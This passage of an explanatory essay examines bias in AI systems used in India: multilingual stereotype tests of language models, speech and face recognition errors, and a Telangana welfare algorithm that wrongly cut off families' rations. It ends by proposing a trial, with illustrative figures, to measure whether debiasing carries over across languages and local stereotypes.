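| Hinglish | 1.30 |

The likely reason is that the averages count every preference for the opposite ending as zero, while the significance tests use the raw scores. If a model scores 2 and −2 on two questions in English, and 1 and 1 in Bengali, both languages average 1 after this adjustment, but the raw averages are 0 and 1. So the English result may be real, but it would mean only that the models preferred the opposite ending more often in English, not that their stereotyped preferences were weaker. The overall effect of language was also small.

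Even a large gap would not prove that English safety training caused it, because the study did not compare any model before and after such training, and one of the six models, GPT-2, never had it. Four commercial models showed the strongest stereotypes in English, which is the opposite of what the paper concluded about the open models. These four are embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, so their results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would answer a question in Hindi.

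### Speech, faces and welfare records

Voice assistants add another source of error, because they have to recognise the words before a language model can respond. Bhatnagar points out that people who read little, or who find Indian scripts awkward to type, depend on voice the most. Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates Across Thousands of NPTEL MOOC Videos*, tested YouTube's captions and OpenAI's Whisper on English lectures by Indian instructors. Accuracy varied with the speaker's sex, age, home region and rate of speech, but not with caste. University lecturers have had years of practice in formal English, however, so this result is weak evidence of how well such systems would recognise a farm worker who speaks a regional dialect of Hindi.

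Improvements in face analysis for one population may not extend to another. By 2018, companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, at least on photographs of African and European politicians. Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, later tested four commercial tools on Indian faces. All four misjudged women's sex more often than men's, and some error rates for Indian women were much higher than earlier studies had found for women elsewhere. The study did not test any product before and after an update, so it can't show whether a fix failed to work on Indian faces or the product had never been fixed.

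A database error can matter more to a family that depends on food rations than anything a chatbot writes. The state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link people's records across government departments and judge whether they qualify for welfare. Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes eligible families who lost their rations. In one case, the system had linked a poor household to a car owned by another man with a similar name.

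Debiasing a language model would not help that family. The remedy is a stricter rule for matching records and a check by a person before the rations stop. False matches may also be more frequent for some castes or religions, because officials spell Indian names in several ways in English and some communities share a few very common names. To find out, the state would have to visit a random sample of rejected families from each group and publish the share it had wrongly turned away.

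### A trial that would measure transfer

The language-model studies leave two questions entangled. A method may fail in Hindi because the model learned the fix only in English, or because the fix concerned American stereotypes and the Hindi questions concern caste. A trial can separate these by testing one model before and after mitigation on four sets of questions. The figures here are invented, and use the original BBQ score:

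| Questions | Before | After debiasing in English on imported stereotypes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, imported stereotypes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| English, local stereotypes | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Hindi, imported stereotypes | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Hindi, local stereotypes | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

In this example, 60% of the original improvement remains when only the language changes (0.09/0.15), 40% remains when only the stereotype changes (0.06/0.15), and 13% remains when both change. A developer with these results should first add caste and region to the training examples, then translate them. If the results in the second and third rows were swapped, translation should come first.

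The imported questions should cover stereotypes that exist in both countries, such as those about age, so that a low score is informative in both. Native speakers should write the local questions in their own language instead of translating them from English. Besides Hindi, the trial should include Hinglish, at least one language from another family, such as Tamil, and one with much less text online, such as Assamese. Some questions should name the group, and others should give only a surname or another cue, because models can pass the first kind and fail the second.

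Testing two more versions of the model would make the results easier to interpret. One would get the same amount of extra training on neutral text, to show how much of the change comes from extra training of any kind. The other would get debiasing examples in the Indian languages. The testers should also check that each version still answers correctly, replies in the user's language and keeps the word "Dalit" when a user has chosen it.

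The number of separate scenarios matters more than the number of questions. *BharatBBQ* has 3,864 caste questions in each language, but they come from 25 templates. If the effect of debiasing varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 templates has a standard error of 0.04, twice the reduction in the last row of the table. With 400 templates, the standard error falls to 0.01, just small enough to distinguish that reduction from zero.

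Researchers could run this trial now on an open model. For ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, outsiders can compare one release with the next, but releases differ in many ways besides bias training. Only the companies have the versions from just before and just after that training.
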